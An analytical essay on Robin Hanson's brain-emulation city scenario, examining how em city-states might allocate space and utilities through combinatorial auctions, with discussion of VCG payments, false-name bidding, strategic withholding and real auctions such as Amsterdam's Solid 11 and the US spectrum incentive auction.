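# Governing cities of brain emulations with decision markets and auctions

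## The emulation city-state and what it has to govern

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, match every cell in the scan to a model of how cells of that type turn incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a large, fast computer. Nobody has done this for a human. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls such a mind an "em". His book *The Age of Em* (2016, expanded edition 2018) describes a world in which ems do nearly all the work and live mostly in a few very dense cities. Hanson suggests that ems might govern these cities by auctioning space and utilities and taking policy advice from speculative markets. He also expects groups of copies to form alliances and compete for influence. Whether such arrangements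 would keep many rival groups in balance or help one become more powerful than the others depends a good deal on what an em city is like.

### Copies, clans, spurs and safes

An em reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour inside the brain, as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the contrasting example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An em would either have the memory or report that it did not.

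In conversation with Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compared emulation to moving old software onto a new computer. A programmer can rewrite the software, which requires understanding it, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the software runs as it is. Hanson's scenario assumes that people can run a mind but don't understand it well enough to redesign it. They can copy an em, archive it, switch it off, change its speed and apply a limited set of tweaks. So ems keep human ambitions, friendships and grudges, and bring them to their politics.

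Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The typical em, a "kilo-em", runs at 1,000 times human speed and experiences a century in about five weeks.

A new copy of an em starts with exactly the memories and habits of the em it came from, and the two then diverge. An employer can therefore train one worker and make as many copies as it can find hardware for, so the supply of labour grows as fast as factories can build computers. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks exist, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. He also estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, compared with roughly every 15 years now. He bases this growth rate on how long today's factories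 would need to duplicate their own mass, and on how growth sped up between the foraging, farming and industrial eras, though that pattern has very few data points.

All the copies that descend from one original human form a "clan". Employers can copy the best workers without limit, so Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages, though in 2012 he guessed about 300. If a trillion ems lived in 1,000 clans of equal size, each clan would have a billion members. Hanson thinks ems would trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins, and that clans would borrow money, bear legal liability, bargain over labour and act in politics as units. An em city would thus have an enormous population but rather few political actors.

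Most ems at any moment would be "spurs", copies made for a short task that then end or retire to a much slower speed. In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson describes a plumber who wakes up and makes a thousand copies. Each copy does one two-hour job, then all but one end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off, so the plumber remembers a leisurely life. Using spurs cuts the cost of a task by a factor of two or three, but the em learns nothing from it. Many people find the idea horrible, though Hanson argues that ems would see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember a stretch of time.

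Spurs also make possible what Hanson calls a "safe", a sealed computation that lets out only a very short answer. Suppose one em holds a secret that would justify an unpopular decision, and another em doubts this. Each puts a spur into the safe, where one spur shows the evidence and the other examines it. The safe outputs a single bit, yes or no, and the spurs end. The doubter learns only whether they would agree if they knew the secret. Auditors and police could work in a similar way, with spurs that search private records and report only violations. Both parties have to trust that the hardware is sealed and that nobody has tampered with the spurs, but safes would still be a large gain for any government that has to act on confidential information.

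### Why most ems would live in a few cities

Human cities stop growing mainly because of congestion: people have to move their bodies to meet. Ems in virtual reality can leave their brains where they are and exchange signals, which works well as long as the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. The fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Light covers 30,000 km in that time, or 15,000 km there and back, so two people can meet virtually across most of the Earth without noticing the delay. An em that runs *s* times faster reacts in 1/*s* of the time, and the distance shrinks accordingly:

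$$d \approx \frac{15{,}000 \text{ km}}{s}$$

Ems running at 16 times human speed can talk naturally across about 1,000 km, and those at 256 times across about 60 km, the figures Hanson used in the talk. Kilo-ems, which run at 1,000 times human speed, have to be within 15 km of each other. An em at 16 million times human speed could only talk naturally with neighbours a metre away.

Ems would gather in cities for the same reasons humans do, to be near customers, suppliers and colleagues, and congestion would discourage this much less in an em city than in a human one. Signal delay limits how far apart ems can be and still meet easily, but it would not by itself concentrate most of them in a few places. Ems running at kilo-em speed or slower could deal with the entire city without travelling. Hanson concludes that most ems would live in a few big city-states, dense cities that govern themselves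 and compete with one another. He expects such a world to have fewer small wars and more big ones.

Hardware packed this tightly gets hot. In Hanson's scenario, branching systems of cooling pipes fill roughly half of a city's volume, perhaps carrying in slurries of ice and carrying out water near boiling point. Ems would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware. The centre would be taller and denser than the rest of the city and would hold newer machines. It would mostly house faster ems and those whose work depends on many others, though the very fastest would often be on the periphery. Central space would therefore be scarce and expensive, and every tenant there would need pipes, power and structural support that pass through other tenants' space.

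### Three things to decide

The most physical job of the city's government is to allocate space and utilities. In *Em City By Combo Auction*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson observed that central planners lay out today's big computing centres, mostly with uniform parts in regular structures. He doubted that this would work for a whole city, where many organisations own the hardware and replace it piecemeal. His alternative is a combinatorial auction, in which bidders name prices for whole packages, such as a volume of space with power and cooling.

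The city also has to choose policies, including the rules of that auction. For these choices, Hanson proposes decision markets, which forecast an outcome such as city profit under each option.

Somebody must have the authority to adopt these methods and abide by the results, and deciding who may well be the hardest of the three tasks. Elections by head count fail when a candidate's supporters can copy themselves. Hanson thinks that weighting votes by emulation speed could work, and that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate city politics whatever the voting rule. The tasks also affect one another. An auction moves money and prime locations between clans, and the clans that gain from it will want to write the rules for the next auction.

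### Why Hanson expects new institutions

The argument rests mostly on competition. Hanson holds that em firms, clans and cities would compete harder than organisations do today, so less productive ways of organising people would disappear sooner, as would less productive machines. He calls institutions "social technologies" and expects them to improve as physical technologies do. The growth rate strengthens the argument somewhat. If two cities start at the same size and one doubles every three weeks while the other doubles every four, the faster one will be about twenty times as large after a year. If better allocation of cooling or better choice of policy accounts for a difference like that, the slower city must copy its rival's methods or become insignificant.

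I think this supports less than it first appears to, partly because the competition is an assumption. In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a low-regulation, competitive world as the economist's standard reference point, and added that he wasn't ruling out regulation or concentrations of power. Selection can work on thousands of firms, but among a handful of city-states, luck, location and an early start could easily outweigh the quality of institutions. Competition between cities also rewards whatever makes a city grow or survive, which might be a clever auction but could equally be a strong central ruler. Hanson believes such a ruler would be more feasible among ems than among humans.

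Hanson also argues that the timing would favor reform. Rich, stable places see little reason to try disruptive reforms, and he despairs of today's "comfortable and change-averse cities" ever adopting his auction. Places that competed to host the first em cities would have to change their business, legal and political institutions quickly anyway, and might be willing to try something radical. This seems right to me for the founding years, but it fits the settled era, which most of the book describes, much less well. The economy would double in about three weeks by the clock, but that is 57 years to a kilo-em, so an official in a mature em city would see about one doubling in a working life. Change would feel slower to that official than it does to us, and a city that kept its old institutions through the founding years might keep them for a very long time.

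Hanson's reasoning may be sound, but he has a stake in the forecast that ems would adopt these institutions, because he wants people to adopt them now. He counts himself among the "would-be-rebels" who consider present institutions far from optimal, and in 2012 he was chief scientist at Consensus Point, a company that supplies prediction-market software to firms.

### How firmly he holds it

Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's estimate in the book that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its main assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming that they do. The reviewer agreed that this did not seem overconfident but found the book's level of detail odd, including its two pages on how people in the far future might swear. Writing at Econlib (2016),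 the economist Bryan Caplan accepted the technology for the sake of argument but complained that the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous".

In the interview with Fitch, Hanson replies that he asserts most details only weakly and almost never combines several of them to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject one and keep the rest. That is a fair defence of the swearing, but it helps less with government, because a city that ran auctions, decision markets and clan politics together would need several of the weak claims to be true at once.

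He mostly states his claims about physics and wages as fact, writing that pipes occupy half the volume and that wages fall. He is more careful about government. He writes that city auctions "can" substitute for central zoning, that competitive clans and cities "may" commit to governing by decision markets, and that speed-weighted voting "seems feasible", though it would need intrusive monitoring. "Can" is a claim about feasibility, on which real auctions and market trials provide direct evidence, while "may" is a claim about adoption, which depends on who holds power in the city and what they stand to lose.

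Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived, leaving a substantial period of high demand for em labour. AI progress by late 2026 makes that order of events look unlikely, so the scenario is now about how cities might work if ems did come to do most of the world's labour.

Brain emulation has a long way to go. Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress only in small organisms. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The mapping of fly brains is much further along. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* is about a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain, and hobbyists soon used the data to make videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Patrick Mineault (2026)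 explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly.

### The alternative to many powers

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or an uploaded mind that enhanced itself until it dominated the world. It could even be a moral code, if enough agents accepted it and enforced it on each other.

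By this definition, a tyrant who controls one em city is not a singleton as long as other cities can threaten that rule. A singleton could also leave a thousand clans free to pursue their own ends, provided none of them could overthrow it. The balance of power among clans within a city is therefore distinct from the balance among cities, and either could fail while the other held.

Bostrom names arms races among the problems that a singleton could solve and that separate powers may be unable to. He counts the loss of the pressures that Hanson relies on as a drawback. When there are many states, one with a ruinous economic system falls behind its rivals, some of its people leave, and more successful states give reformers a model, none of which happens under a bad singleton.

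Hanson's main scenario has no singleton, and he lists stronger global governance only as a variation. One reason he gives is that controlling copying worldwide would take strong surveillance, which he thinks is hard to manage. He also considers it quite unlikely that AI software would improve explosively in one small place and suddenly take over the world.

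## Allocating city space and utilities by combinatorial auction

Allocating space and utilities draws on more practical experience than any other job facing an em city's government. Telecoms regulators, bus authorities and an Amsterdam landlord have run combinatorial auctions. Hanson worked on these auctions as a graduate student in the early 1990s and doesn't claim the idea as his own.

Combinatorial auctions let people bid on packages because the parts are often worth little separately. A clan that wants to house a million ems needs volume, power and cooling in the same place. If the city sold these one at a time, the clan might win the volume but lose the cooling, and have to pay for a space where its hardware would overheat.

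### From bids to an allocation

*Office By Combo Auction* introduces the method with an office move. When Hanson's group at NASA changed buildings, people wrote their names on a map of the new offices, and senior staff could bump junior staff. Hanson would instead give each worker a budget of cash or points to bid for a window, a quiet corridor or a desk near particular colleagues. A computer would look for the seating plan with the highest total of bids. It would show a provisional plan after each round, so workers would only have to state the preferences that affected the result.

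Em tenants would have far more to specify. Hanson's list in Overcoming Bias starts with the volume, shape and orientation of a space, openings for swapping parts, and amounts of power and cooling, with price limits. A bid could also specify chemicals to pipe in, waste to pipe out, a limit on surface temperature, a line of sight to the outside, or a signal distance to particular residents. Many terms concern physical risk, such as the weight a structure must support, earthquake stress, vibration, leakage, and the chance of an explosion that might coincide with the loss of distant backups. Others set the legal rules for disputes with neighbours, the length of each commitment and the penalty for breaking it.

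For some of these terms, such as vibration, a tenant states both how much it will tolerate and how much it will cause. A quiet tenant can therefore win a space over a noisy one that bids slightly more, because neighbours sensitive to vibration will pay extra to be next to the quiet one. Zoning rules that keep noisy and quiet uses apart serve the same purpose, but they don't put a price on the noise.

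Utility suppliers also bid, naming the price at which they would use a particular space to deliver, for example, a given amount of cooling to a given place. Suppose a tenant offers 100 for a volume with cooling, a supplier asks 30 to bring the cooling through a duct, and another tenant offers 40 for the space the duct would occupy. The duct adds a net value of 100 − 30 = 70, which is more than 40, so the supplier gets the space. If the other tenant had offered 80, that tenant would have gotten it instead. Revenue from the winning bids would cover the fixed costs of utilities and repay the city's investors.

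Hanson admits that the result may not be the best possible. Office workers would bid too little for conference rooms because each would like the others to pay, and em tenants would underbid for a shared cooling main for the same reason. He suggests adjusting for the expected shortfall in bids. That seems sensible, but somebody has to estimate the shortfall, and the estimate determines how much space private tenants lose to the main.

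### Keeping a place in later rounds

Few tenants would install expensive hardware in a space they might lose at the next auction. In *City By Combo Auction*, Hanson lets bidders ask for an option to keep a similar use at the same price in later periods, and name the compensation they would receive if the city revoked it. If a tenant pays 100 per period and has named compensation of 150, the city gains in that period from moving the tenant out only if a newcomer offers more than 250.

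A large compensation clause gives the tenant security but makes it harder for the city to reallocate the space, so the city ought to charge for it. Futures markets in later winning bids could help set the charge. If traders expect the space to fetch 130 next period, a promise to rent it for 100 costs the city about 30. If most tenants bought long-term options, though, each auction would reallocate only what was left over, and the system would start to resemble ordinary property rights.

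Hanson later proposed a way to reallocate land continuously. In *Fine Grain Futarchy Zoning Via Harberger Taxes*, owners declare a value for their property, pay tax in proportion to it, and must sell to anyone who offers that amount. Declaring a lower value reduces the tax but raises the risk of losing the property. Because every property always has a price, a buyer can assemble a whole block at once. *Fix Zoning Via Self-Set Tax Package Buys* proposes that an investor buy up an area, change the restrictions that its properties impose on one another, and sell most of the properties back to their original owners.

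Both schemes leave a bargaining problem. The original owners know that the investor needs to sell and may hold out for a low price. Hanson at first wanted to let owners reclaim a property by paying 1% of its new declared value. He then ruled this out for properties bought as a block, because the owner of one piece could raise its price and threaten to break up the block. He also found no workable way to make those who gain from a zoning change compensate those who lose. The auction with options at least compensates a tenant who has to leave, which matters in a city where one tenant's departure could mean cutting another's coolant pipe.

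### A developer, a zoning board or an auction

A single developer who owned the whole city could negotiate with everyone and would have good reason to put noisy hardware where it did the least harm, since a bad layout would lower total rents. The drawback is the developer's power over each tenant. Hanson compares such a developer to the political machines that ran big American cities when most of their great infrastructure was built. Cities dismantled the machines because people disliked unchecked power, and he thinks the cities lost the ability to coordinate as a result.

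Zoning boards have less power, but they tend to serve their own districts. If every district limits density to keep poorer people out, the city has nowhere to house workers it needs. Schleicher (2013) observes in *City Unplanning* that many of the biggest American cities have come to restrict development substantially, even though developers remain important in their politics. A Cato Institute article attributes this to the lack of competition between parties in local legislatures. Without party discipline, members can't enforce a deal that spreads unwanted buildings across districts, so they trade votes for each other's restrictions.

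In Hanson's auction, a district that objected to a hot, noisy installation would have to outbid whoever wanted to build it. Like the developer, the auctioneer seeks the most valuable layout for the whole city, but through published rules instead of private deals. The auctioneer must control all the space at the start, because if existing tenants own their locations, any one of them can block a new cooling main and demand most of the gain from building it.

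*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) describes how the US Congress solved the holdout problem in broadcasting. Mobile carriers wanted a continuous block of radio frequencies, and any television station within the block could have obstructed this by refusing to sell. A 2012 law guaranteed every station an interference-free channel, but not necessarily the one it already had, so the regulator could move stations that refused. An em city could likewise promise a tenant the same volume, cooling and signal distance at a different address. This promise might be easier to keep than it was in broadcasting, because ems can move by copying themselves onto other hardware.

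### Choosing the winning bids

Once the bids are in, the auctioneer has to find the compatible set with the highest total. Let bid *t* offer a price $p_t$ for a set of lots $L_t$ and need an amount $c_{tu}$ of utility *u*, of which the city has $C_u$. Set $x_t$ to 1 if the bid wins and 0 if it loses. The winner-determination problem is then

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_t p_t x_t$$

subject to

$$\sum_{t:\,l\in L_t} x_t \le 1 \ \text{ for every lot } l, \qquad \sum_t c_{tu}x_t \le C_u \ \text{ for every utility } u, \qquad x_t\in\{0,1\}.$$

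The first condition stops the city from selling a lot twice, and the second keeps the winners' total use of utilities within the capacity of the pipes and cables. A further condition allows only one of a bidder's named alternatives to win. A supplier's bid takes the same form, with a negative price and a negative use of the utility. A bid that depends on being near a particular clan can win only if one of that clan's bids for a nearby space also wins.

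This problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of bids, and such a method would also solve a large family of other hard problems. A special case shows why. If every bid offers a price of 1, each bid can be drawn as a dot, with a line between any two bids that include the same lot. The auctioneer must then find the largest group of dots with no lines between them, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Any pattern of dots and lines can arise, because one can invent a lot for each line and include it only in the two bids at the line's ends. An efficient method for every auction would therefore also solve the dot problem efficiently.

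The number of possible packages also makes bidding difficult. A building with 125 lots has $2^{125}-1$ packages, or about $4\times10^{37}$. *Combinatorial auction design for real-estate markets*, by Goossens, Onderstal and colleagues, describes an auction for such a building in which bidders could ask only for suitable groups of adjacent lots or for an entire floor, which reduced the number of packages to 1,214. Finding the winning bids remains NP-hard even with all the lots in a single row if bidders may name alternatives but win only one. If each bidder names just one package, a fast method exists for one or two rows. *Winner Determination in Geometrical Combinatorial Auctions*, by Vangerven, Goossens and Spieksma (2016), extends such methods to more rows for connected packages without gaps.

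An em city would have less of this helpful structure. Its lots would stack in three dimensions, and a package might include a volume near the centre and a thin duct that winds out to the edge. Goossens and colleagues also assumed that tenants don't care who their neighbours are, but one of the main things Hanson's em tenants would pay for is a short signal distance to particular neighbours.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, though, and many practical problems are much easier. In tests with random bids, Goossens and colleagues solved problems with 2,500 bidders and 40 bids each in about eight minutes on average, and at most 14, on ordinary computers from around 2012. A city could also accept a very good allocation instead of the best one, since it would mainly need to improve on what a zoning board would choose.

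### What the winners pay

The auctioneer could charge winners what they bid, but then every bidder would try to guess the lowest offer that would still win. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments remove this reason to bid low. Each winner pays the value that its presence takes away from the other bidders:

$$\text{payment}_i = V_{-i} - (V - b_i)$$

Here $V$ is the total of the winning bids, $b_i$ is the winner's own bid, and $V_{-i}$ is the highest total the auctioneer could reach without that bidder.

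Suppose X offers 10 for lots A and B together, Y offers 6 for A, and Z offers 7 for B. Y and Z win, because 6 + 7 = 13 is more than 10. Each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. Without Y, X would win both lots, which it values at 10. With Y, the other bidders get only Z's 7, so Y pays 10 − 7 = 3. By the same reasoning, Z pays 10 − 6 = 4. Y would pay 3 whether it bid 4, 6 or 60, and if it bid less than 3 it would only lose a lot that it values at 6. Honest bidding is therefore Y's best choice whatever the others do, so it need not guess their plans.

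However, the city collects only 7, although X offered 10 for the same two lots. X could approach the city afterwards with an offer of 8, and both would do better than under the auction's result. Economists say this outcome is outside the "core", the set of outcomes that no group of bidders has reason to renegotiate with the seller. VCG also takes a lot of computation, because the auctioneer has to solve the winner-determination problem again for every winner. If one of these searches misses the best answer, someone pays the wrong amount.

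### One clan, many bidders

Copies create a more serious problem. Suppose W values the pair of lots at 8 and faces only X, which again offers 10 for the pair. If W bids honestly, X wins and pays 8. But W could enter under two names, one offering 10 for A and the other 10 for B. These bids total 20 and win. Without the first name, the best total would be 10, the same as the second name's bid, so the first name pays nothing. The second pays nothing for the same reason. W gets both lots for free, the city loses the 8 that X would have paid, and the lots go to the bidder that values them less.

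Researchers call this false-name bidding, or a Sybil attack. An attacker on the internet has to invent the extra identities, but a clan with a billion members already has them, so a rule of one bid per person would do little to stop W.

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) recounts a proof that no combinatorial auction can be both immune to false names and always efficient. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019) cite a worst-case bound in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*. Under reasonable conditions, an auction of *m* items that is immune to false names can guarantee at most $2/(m+1)$ of the best possible total value. That is two-thirds for two lots and under 2% for 125 lots, though typical results could be far better.

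Results for VCG itself are more hopeful. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder can't gain by splitting a bid when the combined valuation of all the other bidders is submodular, meaning that an extra lot adds less value the more lots they already hold. That condition suits interchangeable goods but fails when a volume is nearly worthless without its cooling duct, which would be common in an em city.

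Uncertainty about what rivals want can also deter the attack. Gafni and colleagues consider a bidder that needs two items and values the pair at 1. If its rival would pay 0.8 for the pair, the bidder pays 0.8 under one name but 0.6 if it splits its bid equally between two names. If the rival instead wants a single item at 0.4, splitting raises the bidder's payment from 0.4 to 0.8. With two bidders and two items, honest bidding is an equilibrium if the chance that a bidder wants only one item is at least two-thirds, however bidders' values are distributed. No such general threshold exists for three or more bidders.

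*Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) finds that VCG still reaches the highest total value if all bidders follow a cautious kind of strategy that rules out using false names to bid more than the items are worth. W broke that rule by offering 20 for lots it valued at 8, and a second rival could have left it with a large bill. But W risked little if it knew X was its only rival. Hanson expects the 1,000 leading clans to know one another very well, so em bidders might be harder to deter than the strangers in these models.

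### Identity checks and other payment rules

The most direct defence is to treat each clan as a single bidder. Hanson expects ems to be able to verify whom they are dealing with in most cases, and to want reliable records of their copy histories. The city could use these records to group bids by clan before calculating payments, so that W would gain nothing by using a second name.

This would require the city to check the ancestry of every bidder, and it might group copies that work for rival firms and share no money. It would also miss bids that W paid another clan to place. Two unrelated clans could also collude using the same trick, and no identity check would catch them because they are separate bidders. If one values A at 4 and the other values B at 4, they should lose to X's offer of 10 for both lots, but if each bids 10 for its lot, both win and pay nothing.

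Another defence is to change the payments. A core-selecting rule raises them until the seller and the losing bidders have no reason to strike a different deal, and a common version picks the core payments closest to the VCG ones. Y and Z together have to pay at least X's 10. Their VCG payments fall 3 short, and the common version splits that evenly, so Y pays 4.5 and Z pays 5.5. W, bidding under two names, would likewise have to pay 10 in total, which is more than the lots are worth to W.

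| Winners | Pay what they bid | VCG | Nearest core payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y and Z, bidding 6 and 7 | 6 + 7 = 13 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4.5 + 5.5 = 10 |
| W as two bidders, bidding 10 each | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

The drawback is that bidders can now sometimes gain by understating their values. If Y lowers its bid from 6 to 5, the VCG payments become 3 and 5, and the core payments become 4 and 6. Y saves half a unit, which Z pays instead. Z has the same incentive to underbid, but if they lower their bids to 4 and 5, their total of 9 loses to X even though they value the lots at 13.

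Charging winners what they bid also defeats W, and it is easy to explain. *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) surveys auctions that organisations have run, and every purchasing auction in the survey used this rule. Radio spectrum auctions most often use core-selecting payments. VCG, the rule theorists favour, is used mainly in Facebook's and Google's auctions of display advertisements. Practitioners have mostly given up some of VCG's incentive to bid honestly in exchange for simpler or more defensible payments, and em cities would have an extra reason to do so.

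### Real auctions of space

The closest precedent for Hanson's city is the auction of space in Solid 11, an unfinished building shell in Amsterdam with 7,000 square metres over seven floors. The Dutch housing association Stadgenoot held the auction on 7 May 2011, using an auction design by Goossens and colleagues. Bidders seeking space for homes, shops and offices competed for the same lots. The winner-determination program kept allocations within the capacity of the utility shafts and escape routes, reserved at least 15% of the space for low-income tenants, and allowed no more than three restaurants.

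Bidders submitted secret, binding offers over five rounds and saw the provisional allocation and prices after each round. The researchers had compared formats in a laboratory with groups of eight to ten people, mostly students. They estimated that using a single round would lower revenue, as a share of the maximum, by about 18 percentage points. In the actual auction, 114 bidders took part, and after eight hours 39 of them had rented 95% of the space. Total rent was 67% higher than after the first round. Each round took at most three seconds to solve. *Solids* (2014), the published account, mentions restaurants, boutiques, a dentist and residents among the users.

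The auction also let bidders who wanted several spaces register under several identities. Because winners paid their own bids, using extra identities didn't get them the kind of discount W obtained. Some bidders were puzzled when their bids lost to lower ones for the same space, which happens when the lower bid fits better with bids elsewhere in the building. Similar spaces also sold for different prices, which Goossens and colleagues attributed to the modest number of bidders.

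Solid 11 shows that amateurs can handle package bidding when the software offers them a short list of sensible packages. It leaves open how well the method would work for a whole city, where utilities would be auctioned along with space.

There is little evidence on land. In 1922 an auction of 70 residential sites at Alameda, California, took bids for individual sites and for the whole property. The individual bids totalled $164,243.50, but after an appeal the sellers accepted $350,000 for the whole property. In 1982 economists proposed a combinatorial auction of airport runway slots, because a take-off slot is useless without a landing slot at the other end. Forty years later, Palacios-Huerta and colleagues' list of auctions that have taken place includes Swedish domestic flight routes but no runway slots.

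### The US incentive auction

Much more money was at stake in the American auction that moved television stations to make room for mobile internet, which took 13 months in 2016–17. Stations offered to give up their licences in a reverse auction, and mobile carriers bid for the freed frequencies in a forward auction. If the carriers' bids didn't cover the cost, the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), reduced the amount of spectrum it wanted and tried again.

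The reverse auction started with high prices and lowered them. Before lowering a station's price, a program checked whether the station could still fit on some channel alongside those that had already declined to sell. If it could, the station received a lower offer and chose whether to stay in. If it couldn't, its price froze, and it would sell at that price unless the whole stage failed. Stations offered licences one at a time, so this wasn't strictly a package auction. The combinatorial problem was fitting the stations that didn't sell onto the available channels. An em city would have a similar problem fitting tenants around its pipes.

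The interference data covered 2,990 American and Canadian stations and contained more than 2.5 million constraints. Checking whether a set of stations fits is NP-complete, and the auction could need tens of thousands of checks, each completed within minutes. Standard solvers were too slow, so Newman and colleagues built one that combined eight algorithms, automatically tuned on simulated auctions, and reused earlier solutions. In simulations it solved over 95% of the problems in the time allowed. If a check ran out of time, the auction treated the station as impossible to fit, which could raise the cost but would never produce an unworkable set of channels. An em city's auction could likewise reject any allocation it couldn't check in time.

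The auction raised $19.8 billion, paid $10.05 billion to 175 broadcasters, and left the government more than $7 billion after costs. Its weak point was that many owners had several stations, and an owner who withholds one can make the others harder to replace and so raise their prices. The theory behind the design doesn't account for this, because it treats each station as an independent bidder, for which honest bidding is best.

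Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, estimated what each station was worth and simulated the auction with and without this strategy. Withholding raised total payouts by 13.5% at the amount of spectrum the auction finally cleared, and by 42.4% at its larger initial target. Owners of a single station gained almost as much as the others, and withholding a few stations was enough to raise payouts. Private equity firms that had bought stations before the auction sold 40% of them in the auction and another 54% soon afterwards. They usually took a loss on the later sales, which fits the strategy.

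I think this matters more for em cities than false names do, if we take Hanson's picture of clans seriously. A clan with ten blocks near the centre could keep two off the market when the city needed space for a cooling main, and charge more for the other eight. Since the city would already know who owned the blocks, the remedy has to be a rule about what large owners may withhold. Doraszelski and colleagues tested a rule that stopped owners from withdrawing only the stations unlikely to earn much themselves, and it removed between 71% and 89% of the increase in payouts caused by withholding.

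### Running the auction again and again

Combinatorial auctions can recur for decades when the goods stay much the same. Chile has bought school meals this way since 1997, through three-year contracts for about a hundred districts, and its government credits the auctions with saving $40 million a year on spending of around $500 million. New Jersey has bought electricity through them since 2002. Wholesale electricity markets match buyers with sellers for every hour of the following day, taking account of start-up costs and the limits of the network. Google has used combinatorial auctions with an internal currency to divide computing resources among its product groups, and those resources are close to what would be traded in the centre of an em city.

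Combinatorial auctions have a weaker record with physical space. Stadgenoot used its auction design for two more buildings in June 2011, then stopped because it built nothing else of that size. After the American incentive auction, the regulator gave stations another 39 months to change channels, according to TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* (2017). That is longer than the year or two that Hanson roughly guesses the entire em era would last.

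Ems would do some parts of this much faster. A kilo-em could do 13 months of thinking in under ten hours, and could leave a location as soon as matching hardware was free elsewhere. Computers and pipes wouldn't speed up as much. The 14-minute calculation from the Amsterdam tests would feel like almost ten days to a waiting kilo-em. This suggests trading power and cooling very often, and space and ducts much less often. Hanson's single auction for everything seems better suited to founding a city than to running it.

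Failed sales can also leave resources idle for years. The FCC (2026) announced in June that it had raised more than $3.5 billion from 200 licences that bidders had defaulted on or withdrawn from in a 2014 auction. The licences had gone unused since then, and the agency's authority to hold auctions had lapsed for part of that time. An em city would need a quick second-best allocation for any space whose winner failed to pay.

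Bidders might not name enough packages for the auction to work well. In laboratory experiments that Palacios-Huerta and colleagues review, the main cause of poor allocations was that people bid on only a few of the available packages. American freight companies found useful packages slow to prepare and seldom won with them. But the review also reports that in auctions of seven or more bus routes, most operators submitted at least one package bid, with discounts of 5–8% on the separate prices. Clans could have thousands of spurs compare packages, so em bidders might have less trouble than humans, though the auctioneer would have more bids to process.

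Repeating the auction also makes collusion easier. Two bidders can agree not to bid on spaces the other wants. Because bids in Stadgenoot's auction were sealed, nobody could detect a promise broken in the last round in time to respond. If the same clans bid against each other again a week later, they could punish it then.

### Leaked bids and biased rules

Hanson concedes that officials might leak secret bids or bias the rules, but still considers his auction "far less corruptible than today's system". How much a bidder gains from a leak depends on the payment rule. If winners pay what they bid, and Y learns that X has offered 10 for the pair and Z 7 for B, Y could cut its own bid from 6 to just over 3 and still win. Under VCG, Y pays 3 anyway, so the leak wouldn't help it. A leak could still help W a great deal by confirming that X was its only rival and that the two-name trick was safe.

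VCG also gives the auctioneer an incentive to invent bids. An official who had seen the bids of Y and Z could make up a rival offering 12.9 for the pair. Y and Z would still win, but they would pay 5.9 and 6.9, almost everything they had bid, and neither could tell that the rival was fake.

Publishing the bids afterwards, as the Amsterdam researchers did on a website, makes this sort of cheating much harder. Anyone can then add up the winning bids, check them against the limits and look for a better combination. Finding one proves that the official answer was wrong. But in a city with frequent auctions, every clan can also learn from the published bids what its rivals are likely to bid next time.

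Hanson suggests giving the calculation to competing firms that keep the bids secret, but any of the firms could leak them. Ems may be able to do better with the safe, the sealed computation described earlier. A challenger's spur could search the bids inside the safe for a better allocation and release only a single bit indicating whether one exists. The public would still have to trust the hardware and trust that the bids inside were real.

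Biased rules are harder to deal with, because someone has to use discretion to define the lots, set reserve prices and decide how much vibration is acceptable. In the American auction, the permitted level of interference between stations affected how easily one could replace another, and so how much money owners could extract. When the US divided an earlier sale of spectrum into almost 500 regions, it may have lost a great deal of value. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues cite an estimate that four large regional licences would have been 48% more efficient. Choices like these can affect the outcome even if nobody acts corruptly. A vibration limit that only one clan's hardware could meet would give that clan part of the city centre, while appearing to be an ordinary engineering standard.

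Officials can also change the rules late in an auction. Private companies that buy through combinatorial auctions often adjust their constraints after seeing the bids, then solve the allocation problem again. This helps a firm choose suppliers, but in a city it would give officials back much of the discretion that Hanson wants to remove. Even the Alameda sale of 1922 involved a dispute over whether someone had offered $405,000 for the whole property.

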